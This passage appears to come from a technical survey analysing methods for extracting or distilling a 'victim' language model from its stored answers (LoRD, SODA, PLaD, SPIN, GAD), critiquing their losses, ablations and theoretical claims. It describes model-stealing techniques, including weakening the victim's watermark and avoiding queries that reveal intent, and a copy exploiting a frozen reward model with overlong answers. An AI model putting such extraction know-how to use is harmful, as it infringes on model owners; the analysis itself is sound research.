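LoRD's actual training steps also differ from this idealised one. They raise the probability of the copy's earlier positive responses and lower that of its earlier negative ones, so a candidate can become more probable just because it resembles an earlier positive response. A wrong label can therefore make similar wrong labels more likely later.

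The order of the steps in the published algorithm creates another complication. Each period begins with $\theta_t$ equal to $\theta_{t-1}$, and the copier visits each prompt once. For the first prompt, both changes are zero and the label is arbitrary. For every later prompt, the changes come from updates on other prompts, because the copy has not yet trained on this prompt's answer in the current period. These changes can still be informative if all the prompts belong to one task, such as translation from German. This reading fits Liang's (2026) short summary on his website, *LoRD*, which describes the core idea as exploiting relationships between the victim's outputs on similar inputs. An implementation could instead store each candidate's log-probability when the copy writes it. The comparison would then span a full period of training, including a step on the prompt's own answer.

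Label quality matters a great deal. If the labels were random, each of the two candidates would be equally likely to be pushed up or down, so the expected push would be zero and the pairs would add only noise to the training.

### When the victim's answer replaces the positive

At first the copy may write two poor candidates, and the better of them would be a bad example to learn from. LoRD therefore substitutes the victim's answer in some cases, which Liang and colleagues call a cold start. In their algorithm, the substitution happens when

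$$P_{\theta_t}(y^+\mid x)<\tau_1\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta(y^+)<\tau_2,$$

with $\tau_1=0.8$ and $\tau_2=-0.1$. In their explanation of the method, however, they attach $\tau_1$ to the change and $\tau_2$ to the probability, and they substitute the victim's answer if either test fails. The algorithm's assignment is almost certainly the intended one, because a probability can never be below −0.1.

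The choice between "and" and "or" matters because the first test in the algorithm is nearly always met. A complete response almost never has a probability as high as 0.8. Candidate A's log-probability of −40.5, for example, corresponds to about 3 in a billion billion. In practice, the substitution therefore depends on the second test. With "or", the first test alone would trigger the substitution nearly every time, and the copy's own responses would hardly ever serve as positives.

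| Larger of the two changes | Algorithm as published | Same thresholds with "or" | Thresholds as in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | Keep the candidate | Use the victim's answer | Keep the candidate |
| +0.5 | Keep the candidate | Use the victim's answer | Use the victim's answer |
| −0.3 | Use the victim's answer | Use the victim's answer | Use the victim's answer |

The published algorithm uses the victim's answer only when both candidates have lost more than about 10% of their probability. This probably happens most often early in training, when the copy is moving away from its original behavior. The threshold of 0.8 would have a practical effect if an implementation averaged the log-probability over tokens. For example, a 200-token response with a log-probability of −40.5 has an average token probability of 0.82, so it would pass the threshold.

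The algorithm handles the first period separately because the copy hasn't generated any pairs yet. In this period, the copy generates one negative response per prompt. The algorithm uses the prompts themselves as the positives, but presumably this is a mistake and they should be the victim's answers.

### The loss

The first part of the loss is the objective term, which contrasts the two candidates:

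$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}=-\left[\log P_{\theta_t}(y^+\mid x)-\log P_{\theta_t}(y^-\mid x)\right].$$

For candidates A and B it is $-[-40.5-(-38.4)]=2.1$. Training reduces it by making A more probable relative to B.

Liang and colleagues derive this term from policy-gradient reinforcement learning, treating the difference in log-probability as a reward. The standard method uses a fixed number as the reward, but here the copier differentiates the reward itself. The resulting step is the same as the standard method's step with a reward of +1 for the positive response and −1 for the negative. A candidate that wins narrowly therefore counts as much as one that wins by a wide margin.

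The 2024 derivation also scales the reward by a ratio that includes the victim's probability for its own answer. A copier with text-only access cannot know that probability, and the algorithm's loss omits it.

The second part, the regularisation term, ties the copy to the victim's answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=-\operatorname{clip}\!\left[\log P_{\theta_t}(y^{\text{vic}}\mid x)-\log P_{\theta_t}(y^-\mid x)\right].$$

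If the copy gives the victim's answer a log-probability of −45.0, the difference from B is −6.6, and the term adds 6.6 to the loss as long as the difference is within the clip's limits. The algorithm doesn't specify these limits. An upper limit stops the copy from widening the gap forever. A lower limit such as −1 would be harmful because the gradient for this prompt would be zero, so training on it wouldn't raise the probability of the victim's answer, which the copy still rates as improbable.

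The complete loss in the example is 8.7. B appears in both terms, so training pushes its log-probability down twice as hard as it pushes up that of either A or the victim's answer. Both terms depend only on differences between log-probabilities, so LoRD can suffer from likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues found displacement to be worst for similar responses, and two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often similar.

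A weight $\lambda_1$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\lambda_1)\left[\log\frac{P_{\theta_t}(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y^-\mid x)}\right]-\lambda_1\operatorname{clip}\!\left[\log\frac{P_{\theta_t}(y^{\text{vic}}\mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

Liang and colleagues print this formula without the two minus signs. Minimising their version would make A less probable and B more probable, the opposite of what they describe and of what the loss in their algorithm does. The default, $\lambda_1=0.5$, weights both terms equally. A smaller value makes the copy learn more from its own responses, which Liang and colleagues expected to weaken any watermark it picks up from the victim. With $\lambda_1=1$, the copy's own positive response drops out, leaving a contrast between the victim's answer and the negative response.

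The default version of LoRD also passes the loss through a sigmoid to normalise it. If this is a bare sigmoid, without the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry loss, the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly would have very little influence on training, unlike under the Bradley–Terry loss. The slope of a sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. At a loss of 8.7 it is about 1,500 times smaller than at zero, so the example would contribute almost nothing.

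### What happens when parts are removed

Liang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss by removing or changing them one at a time. They trained the copy to translate German into English with 16 queries. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words, and Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that the translation and the reference share in the same order.

| Version | BLEU-4 | BERTScore (F1) | Rouge-L (F1) |
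|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LoRD | 27.06 | 91.44 | 56.09 |
| Without the sigmoid | 23.77 | 91.38 | 50.39 |
| Regularisation term uses $y^+$ in place of $y^-$ | 25.87 | 90.19 | 54.12 |
| Without the regularisation term | Did not converge | Did not converge | Did not converge |

The failure in the last row is the clearest evidence that LoRD cannot work with the copy's own pairs alone. Without the regularisation term, the victim's answer enters the loss only through the occasional substitution, and nothing limits the gap between the copy's two responses.

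The evidence on the sigmoid is weaker. Liang and colleagues conclude that it isn't essential because the copy still trains without it, although BLEU-4 falls by 3.3 points. That fall may not mean much, since their main results give LoRD a BLEU-4 score of 30.8 on the same task with the same number of queries, 3.7 points above the complete method's score in the ablation. This unexplained difference is larger than the apparent effect of the sigmoid, and the paper reports no measure of spread for the ablation scores.

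The third row is more revealing than it looks. When the regularisation term contrasts the victim's answer with $y^+$, and the clip is inactive, the two terms add up to

$$-\log P(y^+)+\log P(y^-)-\log P(y^{\text{vic}})+\log P(y^+)=\log P(y^-)-\log P(y^{\text{vic}}).$$

The copy's own positive response cancels out, so the copy learns only to prefer the victim's answer to the losing candidate. BLEU-4 drops by just 1.2 points. This suggests that the copy's own positive response, LoRD's most unusual component, contributes little to the score.

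### The resemblance to preference training

Liang and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect LoRD to beat plain likelihood training. Their Proposition 1 states that LoRD's learning procedure is consistent with preference training because both train the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of a positive and a negative response.

The proof starts from a preference loss with a sigmoid and a reference model, then drops both and keeps the difference in log-probability. This shows that LoRD and preference training are related, but the sigmoid and the reference model restrain preference training, and without them the two procedures can give different results. LoRD also takes its labels from shifts in the copy's own probabilities rather than from human judgements about quality.

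Even an exact match would not establish an advantage, because likelihood training can approach the victim's distribution however the victim was trained. If reinforcement learning did make a victim harder to copy by likelihood training, as Liang argues, LoRD's lead should be larger for a victim after preference training than for the same model before it. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose only victims that had gone through preference training, so their experiments cannot test this.

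### The convergence claim

Proposition 2 (a theorem in the 2024 version) states that LoRD, likelihood training and distillation all lead to the victim's distribution once their losses reach zero. This is correct for distillation, because its loss measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they match.

In likelihood training, by contrast, a loss of zero on a single stored answer amounts to memorising it, because the copy must give that answer a probability of 1. Suppose the victim answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A perfect copy does the same, and its average loss is 0.61. As answers accumulate, the average loss approaches 0.61 rather than zero.

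The proof for LoRD reaches a similar result. At zero loss, the copy's positive response matches the victim's answer and has probability 1, while the negative response has probability 0. Liang and colleagues add that this limit "cannot be reached", because the copy would never generate a response that has zero probability, and its two candidates usually differ little. If the copy did reach the limit, it would always give the same stored answer to a given prompt.

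The density-ratio theorem for Bradley–Terry scores does not show that LoRD reproduces the victim's distribution either. The theorem requires positives from the victim and negatives from a known source, but both of LoRD's candidates come from the copy. LoRD may still produce a useful model, but no published result shows that it reproduces the victim's distribution.

### Query complexity

Liang and colleagues also argue that LoRD needs fewer queries. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, prompts of $N_Q$ tokens and responses of $N_R$ tokens, they put the ideal number of queries for likelihood training at $O(V^{N_Q}\cdot V^{N_R})$, enough to cover every response to every prompt. For LoRD they reduce this to $O(V^{N_Q}\cdot C)$, for a constant $C$, because the copy can explore possible responses by itself.

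These expressions count possible texts. They do not bound sample complexity, the number of queries needed to bring the copy's error below a chosen level. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 20 tokens, even the smaller expression is about $10^{94}$ queries, whereas the experiments used 16 or 64. A neural network learns from so few because it generalises from one text to similar ones. Neither method's expression accounts for this generalisation.

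The copier also learns nothing new about the victim from the copy's exploration. Exploration produces more candidates, but the same stored answer is the only evidence of which ones the victim would write. The separate, experimental case for saving queries is based on a test in which LoRD levelled off with 87% fewer queries than likelihood training.

### Preference overfitting

The idea behind the query argument is easier to test. Liang and colleagues expect LoRD to reduce preference overfitting, in which the copy memorises a few of the victim's answers, because LoRD also trains the copy on other wordings.

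To look for it, they compared the copies' next-token probabilities with the few that GPT-3.5-turbo returned at each position. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and a low value means a sharp distribution. Rank correlation is 1 when two models put the candidate tokens in the same order. On test prompts, they found:

| Copy | Entropy | KL divergence between copy and victim | Rank correlation with victim |
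|---|---|---|---|
| Before extraction | 0.269 | 0.471 | 0.680 |
| Plain likelihood training | 0.275 | 0.032 | 0.274 |
| LoRD | 0.122 | 0.033 | 0.640 |

The rank correlations support the hypothesis. With likelihood training, the correlation fell from 0.780 on the training prompts to 0.274 on the test prompts, while with LoRD it fell from 0.880 to 0.640. But the copy's correlation on the test prompts was already 0.680 before extraction, so LoRD preserved most of the existing agreement. Rank correlation also gives the same weight to a swap between two improbable tokens as to a swap between the top two.

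The KL divergence, however, shows little sign of memorisation. For likelihood training it was 0.029 on the training prompts and 0.032 on the test prompts, and on the test prompts the two methods were practically equal. Liang and colleagues also write that likelihood training produces consistently sharper distributions than LoRD, but by their entropy figures LoRD's distributions are sharper on both sets of prompts. LoRD's low entropy is to be expected from a contrastive objective that concentrates probability on a few favoured responses.

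### Where a gain could come from

LoRD and plain likelihood training receive the same prompts and the same answers from the victim, so any advantage LoRD has must come from how the copy uses them. LoRD may draw on what the copy already knows. A model that can translate will write several acceptable versions of a sentence, and by making those nearest to the victim's answer more likely, LoRD may teach translation skill as well as the victim's wording. This would explain why LoRD sometimes did worse than likelihood training when the copy had fewer than a billion parameters, since a model that small rarely writes a candidate worth reinforcing.

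The gain could also come from lowering the probability of the copy's poor responses, which doesn't require a positive response from the copy. The ablation fits this explanation somewhat better. Extra computation may also contribute. Liang and colleagues regard the comparison as fair because both methods train on the same prompt-answer pairs, but in every period LoRD also has the copy write and score two new responses to each prompt.

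## Pairing the victim's answers with the copy's own

The simpler alternative to LoRD always uses the victim's answer as the positive response and the copy's answer to the same prompt as the negative. The copier doesn't need to label the responses, and each pair needs only one stored answer from the victim and one response from the copy, which requires no queries to the victim.

This pairing assumes that the victim nearly always writes the better answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues call a small copy's responses before training "almost strictly inferior" to those of a frontier model. The assumption is plausible when the gap is that wide. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to compare models' answers with reference answers on prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-5-Chat won 53% of its comparisons,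 and an unmodified Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters won 12%.

The gap can be much narrower. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *PLaD*, paired victims with copies about half their size and had a reward model compare the two answers to each prompt. They also measured how often the copy's answers beat human-written ones, before and after training on the pairs:

| Victim and copy | Task | Victim's answer preferred | Copy's win rate before | Copy's win rate after |
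|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 13B and 7B | Summaries | 64.9% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B and 1.3B | Summaries | 60.8% | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B and 1.3B | Dialogue | 55.2% | 8.7% | 10.4% |
| LLaMA-2, 13B and 7B | Dialogue | 54.0% | 25.6% | 27.7% |

The reward model is only about 70% accurate on both tasks. If its errors were random and equally likely in either direction, the victim's answer would really be better in about 75% to 85% of the summary pairs and 60% to 64% of the dialogue pairs, which is still well short of "nearly always".

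The copies gained most where the victim won most often, but there were only four settings, and the copy of the strongest victim also had the most room to improve.

### What the copy learns when the victim is not better

The density-ratio theorem implies that the best score for a response measures how typical it is of the victim compared with the copy. Training on these pairs therefore moves the copy towards the victim even when the victim's answers are no better. This is not a drawback for a copier who wants fidelity, but it can be a serious one for a copier who wants capability.

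The assumption that the victim's answer is better becomes generally unreliable when the copy is strong. Chen, Wang and colleagues limit their method to small copies and expect it to run into problems at around 72 billion parameters, but a smaller model can already match the victim. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4o graded answers on a scale where 50 means parity with its own. On one set of 80 open-ended prompts, an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 and the victim, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.9. Pairs from those prompts would teach the copy to abandon answers that GPT-4o rated as highly as the victim's.

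The pairing does more damage when the victim is wrong. For example, suppose the copy answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the victim only 60% of the time, and both give the same wrong answer otherwise. The correct answer's score is $\log(0.6/0.9)\approx-0.41$, and the wrong answer's is $\log(0.4/0.1)\approx1.39$. If the untouched copy is also the reference model, DPO trained to its optimum with $\beta=1$ lowers the copy's accuracy to the victim's 60%, as plain likelihood training would. With $\beta=0.5$, the copy's accuracy falls to 20%.

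Easy prompts cause a milder problem. If both models write exactly the same answer, the two halves of the gradient cancel and the copy learns nothing from the pair. If both answers are correct but worded differently, the remaining differences are in length, layout and tone. On prompts from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions, GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 149 tokens and those of an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 220. Length alone would help to distinguish them, so the copy could learn to write shorter answers that are no better.

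Mislabelled pairs may still matter less than we would expect from their number. Zhang and colleagues replaced growing shares of their pairs with pairs ranked by a reward model. The copies improved only slightly, even though a reward model also judged the results. A mislabelled pair still teaches the copy to write like the victim, and in these experiments the victim was better on average.

### Fixed pairs before SODA

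Using a model's own output as the negative became prominent in January 2024 with Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), a method from Chen, Deng and colleagues in which each round's model supplies the negatives for the next. The positives come from a dataset, and although the researchers describe them as human data, the dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so they were in effect copying a victim.

The formula for DPO's target already implies that a model stops changing once it matches its target. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove this for any convex, decreasing loss. At the start of a round every score is zero, so the logistic loss is 0.69 for every pair. If the model matches the target, a pair with response $a$ as the positive and $b$ as the negative is exactly as common as the reverse. Any change that puts $a$ ahead of $b$ by $d$ lowers the loss on one pair and raises it on the other, and for a convex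 loss $\ell$

$$\tfrac12\left[\ell(d)+\ell(-d)\right]\ge\ell(0).$$

With $d=1$ the average is 0.81, which is worse than 0.69, so no change helps and training stops. Conversely, if the model does not match the target, some other model has a lower loss for some value of $\beta$.

This argument holds even if the target answers are no better than the model's own, but it requires that some setting of the parameters can reproduce the target exactly. A small copy of a large victim usually has no such setting. The argument also concerns averages over whole distributions. With one stored answer per prompt, a model can keep lowering the loss by memorising those answers, even if its distribution already matches the target's.

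Chen, Deng and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained by likelihood on the same dataset. Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1. They interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit, but gains would also shrink if training had stalled before the model matched its target.

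In one of their examples, the model picked up substance and style together. Asked how people in Southampton commute, it at first invented exact figures, such as 55% by car. The dataset's answer opened with a disclaimer about lacking access to current data, then named buses. After one round, the model no longer gave percentages, and it too opened with a disclaimer.

PLaD followed in June 2024 and applied the construction explicitly to distillation. Zhang and colleagues call their pairs "pseudo-preference pairs" because nobody has judged them. For a chosen margin $m$, the loss on a pair is

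$$\max\!\left(0,\;m-\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right).$$

The gradient has a constant weight until the positive response's log-probability exceeds the negative's by $m$, and is zero after that. Omitting the reference model saves memory, but every pair must then reach the same margin, whatever its starting difference. A long answer from the victim starts with a much lower log-probability than a short answer from the copy because longer responses have lower log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues count length normalisation among the design choices that mattered.

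A second version of the loss multiplies the margin by the difference in quality between the two answers, as measured by a separate scoring function. If the answers are equally good, the victim's answer need not be more probable than the copy's. If the copy's answer is better, it can stay more probable without penalty, by up to an amount proportional to the difference. This version relies less on the assumption that the victim's answer is better, but it requires a way to score answers.

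### The SODA pipeline

SODA, which Chen, Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, uses pairs of the same kind but replaces PLaD's loss with DPO. The name stands for Semi On-policy Distillation with Alignment. Their victim was GPT-5-Chat, and their starting point was about 192,000 prompts with its stored answers. The copier then proceeds as follows:

1. The untouched copy writes one response to every prompt. This takes less than half an hour on four graphics processors.
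2. The copier pairs each of these responses, as the negative, with the victim's answer to the same prompt.
3. The copy trains on the victim's answers with plain likelihood training. This is the warm-up.
4. The copier runs DPO on the pairs, starting from the warmed-up copy and also using it as the reference model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues call SODA semi on-policy because the negatives come from the copy as it was before training. In their experiments, the warm-up took three passes over the data and DPO took one, although they describe the warm-up as brief. SODA is therefore closer to ordinary likelihood training followed by a short contrastive stage than to a replacement for likelihood training.

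The pairs never change, so the signal weakens as training proceeds. Once the copy no longer writes as it did before training, lowering the probability of its old responses has little further effect on what it writes. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that many of the copy's original habits, such as wordiness and inventing facts, persist in weaker form throughout training.

### What token probabilities would add

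A copier who can see the victim's token probabilities doesn't have to assume that the copy's response is worse. *DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also raises the probability of the victim's responses and lowers that of the copy's, but it uses a different divergence for each. On the victim's responses it uses a version of the forward KL divergence, which raises the copy's probability where the victim's is high. On the copy's responses it uses a version of the reverse KL divergence, which lowers the copy's probability where the victim's is low. If the victim would have been just as likely to write the copy's response, the loss does little to lower that response's probability, whereas a copier with text-only access would treat it as a negative like any other.

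Both divergences are "skewed", which means that a little of one model's distribution goes into the other's before the comparison. For the copy's responses, the ratio that the loss penalises becomes

$$\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{(1-\alpha)\,\tau(y\mid x)+\alpha\,P_\theta(y\mid x)}\le\frac1\alpha,$$

where $\tau$ is the victim's distribution. With $\alpha=0.1$, the logarithm of the ratio can never exceed 2.3, however improbable the victim finds the response.

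Ko and colleagues show why a limit like this is necessary. An earlier method, DPKD, used the victim as the reference model in DPO. The victim gives the copy's responses very low probabilities, so those responses start with high scores and the loss pushes them down hard. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter victim and a 1.8-billion-parameter copy, the negative log-likelihood of the copy's own responses reached 91, compared with 20 for the victim's. The copy lost some of what it had learned before distillation, and the method often led to degenerate text.

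### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Instead of training the copy directly on pairs, the copier can use them to train a scoring model and let the copy learn from the scores. Ye and colleagues did this in November 2025 with Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Their scoring model, the discriminator, starts as a duplicate of the copy with an extra output layer that turns its final hidden state into a single number, $D(y)$. Training proceeds in these steps:

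1. In a warm-up pass over the data, the copy learns from the victim's answers by plain likelihood training, while the discriminator learns to score the victim's answers above the copy's.
2. For each prompt in a batch, the copy writes a group of eight responses.
3. The discriminator scores them, and a reinforcement-learning step makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less so.
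4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs per prompt, each consisting of the victim's stored answer and one of the new responses, with the Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma\left(D(y^{\text{vic}})-D(y_i)\right)$.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two further passes over the data.

Training the copy raises the scores of its responses, while training the discriminator lowers those scores relative to the victim's. If the copy matched the victim exactly, the discriminator would have no difference to learn from.

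The reinforcement-learning step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It converts the scores $r_1,\dots,r_N$ of a group into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO also limits the size of each update and adds a small penalty for diverging from a reference model.

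After the warm-up, the victim's answer affects the copy only through the discriminator. GAD reinforces the copy's own responses, as LoRD does, and compares them with each other, so none of them has to score higher than the victim's answer. The score still measures resemblance to the victim, so a copy that is right where its victim is usually wrong will learn to stop giving the right answer under GAD too.

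### The choice of loss

Ye and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for discriminators. Cross-entropy treats each response separately and asks whether the victim or the copy wrote it:

$$-\log\sigma\left(D(y^{\text{vic}})\right)-\log\left(1-\sigma\left(D(y_i)\right)\right).$$

A 3-billion-parameter copy trained with the Bradley–Terry loss got a GPT-4o score of 48.9 on the LMSYS test prompts, compared with 47.9 for one trained with cross-entropy. On the other three test sets, the averages were 47.9 and 46.4, respectively. The cross-entropy copy did barely better than one given only plain likelihood training.

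In theory the two losses should give the same result. The ideal cross-entropy score is also the log-density ratio, and the ideal Bradley–Terry score differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. The results probably differ in practice because the Bradley–Terry loss always compares two answers to the same prompt, so the discriminator can ignore whatever varies between prompts, while cross-entropy makes it score all responses on one absolute scale. However, the comparison of the two losses covers only one size of copy.

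A larger discriminator didn't help either. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter copy with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the copy's LMSYS score from 48.9 to 47.8. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two models need to be evenly matched.

### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether the discriminator has to keep training. They gave the copy its usual warm-up, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its output for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward to train the copy. After about 300 steps, the copy was exploiting the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the victim's average on these prompts and close to the 1,536-token limit.

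The discriminator had learned to tell the victim's answers from those of one copy. It had seen few or no 1,300-token responses, so its scores for them were extrapolations, and the copy learned to produce responses that it scored too highly. When the discriminator keeps training, such responses soon appear among its negatives and their scores fall. Ye and colleagues saw no exploitation over thousands of steps when they trained the discriminator this way.

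Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, studied the same weakness in a much simpler scorer, a logistic regression on eight features of a response, including its length. They found that the scorer offered a shortcut through length. A scorer fitted only to the initial copy can reward cues that no longer separate the copy's responses from the victim's, so they refit it as the copy changes.

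Continued training doesn't fully remove the tendency to write longer answers. On the LMSYS test prompts, GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329 tokens. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 345, rising to 414 after GAD. All five copies that Ye and colleagues trained wrote longer answers on these prompts than either the victim or the original models. Ye and colleagues suggest that GAD preserves the copy's original length because the copy learns from its own responses. This fits the results on the Dolly prompts, where the 7-billion-parameter copy's average went from 220 tokens to 225, but not those on the LMSYS prompts.

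The way they chose the final models may have contributed. For each copy, they kept the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with responses of acceptable length. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which probably favours longer answers.

### Groups with nearly equal scores

Cui and colleagues identified a mismatch between GAD's two losses. The Bradley–Terry loss trains the discriminator to separate the victim's answer from the copy's responses, but GRPO needs it to separate the copy's responses from each other. If the victim's answer scores 3 and two of the copy's responses score 1 each, the average loss is 0.127. If the two responses score 2 and 0 instead, their mean is the same but the loss rises to 0.181. For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when all the copy's responses have the same score.

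Nearly equal scores are a problem because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 gave advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Scores of 1.02, 1, 0.99 and 0.99 give the same advantages. GRPO then updates the copy just as strongly, even though the differences between the scores may be pure noise.

In a 1,500-step GAD run, Cui and colleagues found that about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread. This share hardly changed during the run. In a test with a smaller copy, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

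The remedy adds a second term to the discriminator's loss. It sorts the scores in each group and penalises their distance from points at evenly spaced ranks on a bell curve, which forces the scores apart. A further step exaggerates the larger differences before GRPO computes the advantages. The share of groups with nearly equal scores fell to less than 2%, and in all of those the copy had written the same response eight times. The LMSYS score of a 3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-5-Chat, this time given by a different judge, rose from 48.4 to 50.2.

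In principle, the remedy can invent distinctions, because it forces scores apart even when two responses are equally typical of the victim and should score the same. The results give some support to this worry. After one pass of adversarial training, the 3-billion-parameter copy scored 47.5 with the new loss term on its own and 48.4 with ordinary GAD, although the new term was ahead after two passes. The mismatch is also less severe than the argument about a fixed mean might suggest. More than nine in ten of GAD's groups were not flat, because the discriminator usually cannot separate the victim from the copy without also giving higher scores to the copy's responses that look more like the victim's.

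### Cost and stability

Training on fixed pairs takes much less time and uses less memory. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter copy on eight H100 graphics processors in about 4 hours with SODA and about 40 hours with GAD. Peak memory per processor was 27% lower with SODA, at 36.6 GB compared with 50.4 GB. The training time for GAD is in line with that of its inventors, who needed about 30 hours on 16 H100s for a copy twice as large.

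Most of the difference in time comes from generating responses. SODA's copy generates one response per prompt, or about 192,000. A GAD copy generates eight per prompt in each of two passes, or about 3 million, and must do so during training. The extra memory is used by the discriminator, which is as large as the copy. Neither method queries the victim again after its answers are stored, so GAD's extra time and memory are needed only on the copier's hardware.

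The evidence on stability is less one-sided. Chen, Wang and colleagues regard adversarial training as fragile, whereas Ye and colleagues call GAD highly reliable. Re-runs by Ma and colleagues suggest something in between. They checked how often GAD's discriminator scored the victim's answer above a fresh response from the copy. In a run of 748 updates, its accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. At those points it scored the copy's responses higher more often than not, so its rewards were probably a poor guide. Training didn't collapse, however, and GAD improved both models they used as copies. SODA avoids this risk because it has no second model to keep in balance, though its DPO stage can still cause likelihood displacement.

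Wiliński and colleagues compared fixed pairs with a learned scorer more directly, using 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1 and a 3-billion-parameter copy. After a warm-up, DPO on fixed pairs produced a copy that beat its own unmodified version in 82.0% of decided comparisons. The learned scorer produced one that won 85.8%, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Two of the scorer's eight features were helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from a 27-billion-parameter model, which DPO did not use. Those ratings alone were not enough, since a copy trained to maximise them directly won only 73.8%.

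## Asking the victim to rank or grade responses

A copier can also ask the victim which of two responses is better, or ask it to grade each one. The copier then doesn't have to infer the ranking from a response's source or from a change in its probability. But each judgement takes a query and contains much less information than a written answer.

### What a verdict tells the copier

When the victim picks the better of two responses, its choice gives the copier at most one bit of information, and less if the copier could have guessed it. A ranking of $k$ responses gives at most $\log_2(k!)$ bits, because there are $k!$ possible orders. That is 2.6 bits for three responses and 4.6 for four. A score from 1 to 10 gives at most 3.3 bits.

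The information in a written answer depends on how much it surprises the copy:

$$\text{bits}=-\log_2 P_\theta(y^{\text{vic}}\mid x).$$

In the earlier LoRD example, the copy assigned the victim's answer a log-probability of −45.0, or about 65 bits. Many of those bits reflect the choice between equally good wordings, so the gap in useful information is smaller than 65 to 1, though still large.

A verdict has the advantage of being about the copy's own responses. In the earlier example of the committee's decision, LoRD could label the wrong translation as better because it shared more words with the victim's. If the copier instead asks the victim to compare the two candidates, a one-bit answer is enough to identify the correct one. However, if both translations were wrong, the verdict would not reveal a correct one.

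### LoRD's test with GPT-3.5 as the judge

Liang and colleagues tried this alternative to LoRD and called it direct prompting. The copy wrote two translations of a text into English, and the victim, GPT-3.5, had to return only the letter of the better one. The copy then trained on the resulting pairs with Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

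Dividing by the lengths $|y^+|$ and $|y^-|$ stops the loss from favouring short responses, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the positive response should lead. Liang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature makes the copy's responses more varied.

| Method | Queries | Temperature | BLEU-4 | Rouge-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRD | 16 | 0.8 | 27.06 | 56.09 |
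| Direct prompting | 16 | 1.0 | 22.83 | 48.39 |
| Direct prompting | 16 | 1.3 | 21.18 | 47.09 |
| Direct prompting | 16 | 0.8 | 19.82 | 44.04 |
| Direct prompting | 256 | 0.8 | 5.04 | 21.08 |
| Direct prompting | 256 | 1.3 | 0.00 | 11.22 |

Direct prompting scored at least 4.2 BLEU-4 points lower than LoRD with 16 queries, and training failed with 256. Its best version had a slightly higher BERTScore than LoRD, at 91.57 versus 91.44.

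The LoRD scores are identical to those in the German–English ablation, so this was probably the same task. In the main results for that task, the copy's BLEU-4 score was 13.0 at the start and 30.2 after plain likelihood training on 16 written answers. Sixteen verdicts therefore seem to have helped the copy considerably, though less than 16 answers did. The verdicts carry at most 16 bits in total, so most of the improvement must have come from translation skill that the copy already had.

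The comparison is also unequal because LoRD received the victim's translations, while direct prompting received only letters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods that use different kinds of queries may be unfair. They also object that direct prompting needs new judgments from the victim whenever the copy generates new responses, and that its queries would reveal the copier's intention.

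### Is the better of two poor answers any use?

Liang and colleagues suggest that direct prompting did badly because the copy was never shown a correct answer. When both of the copy's translations are poor, the victim must still pick one, and training then makes that poor translation more likely. They note that other methods constrain the model during training. Preference training penalises moving away from the initial model, and LoRD has a regularisation term.

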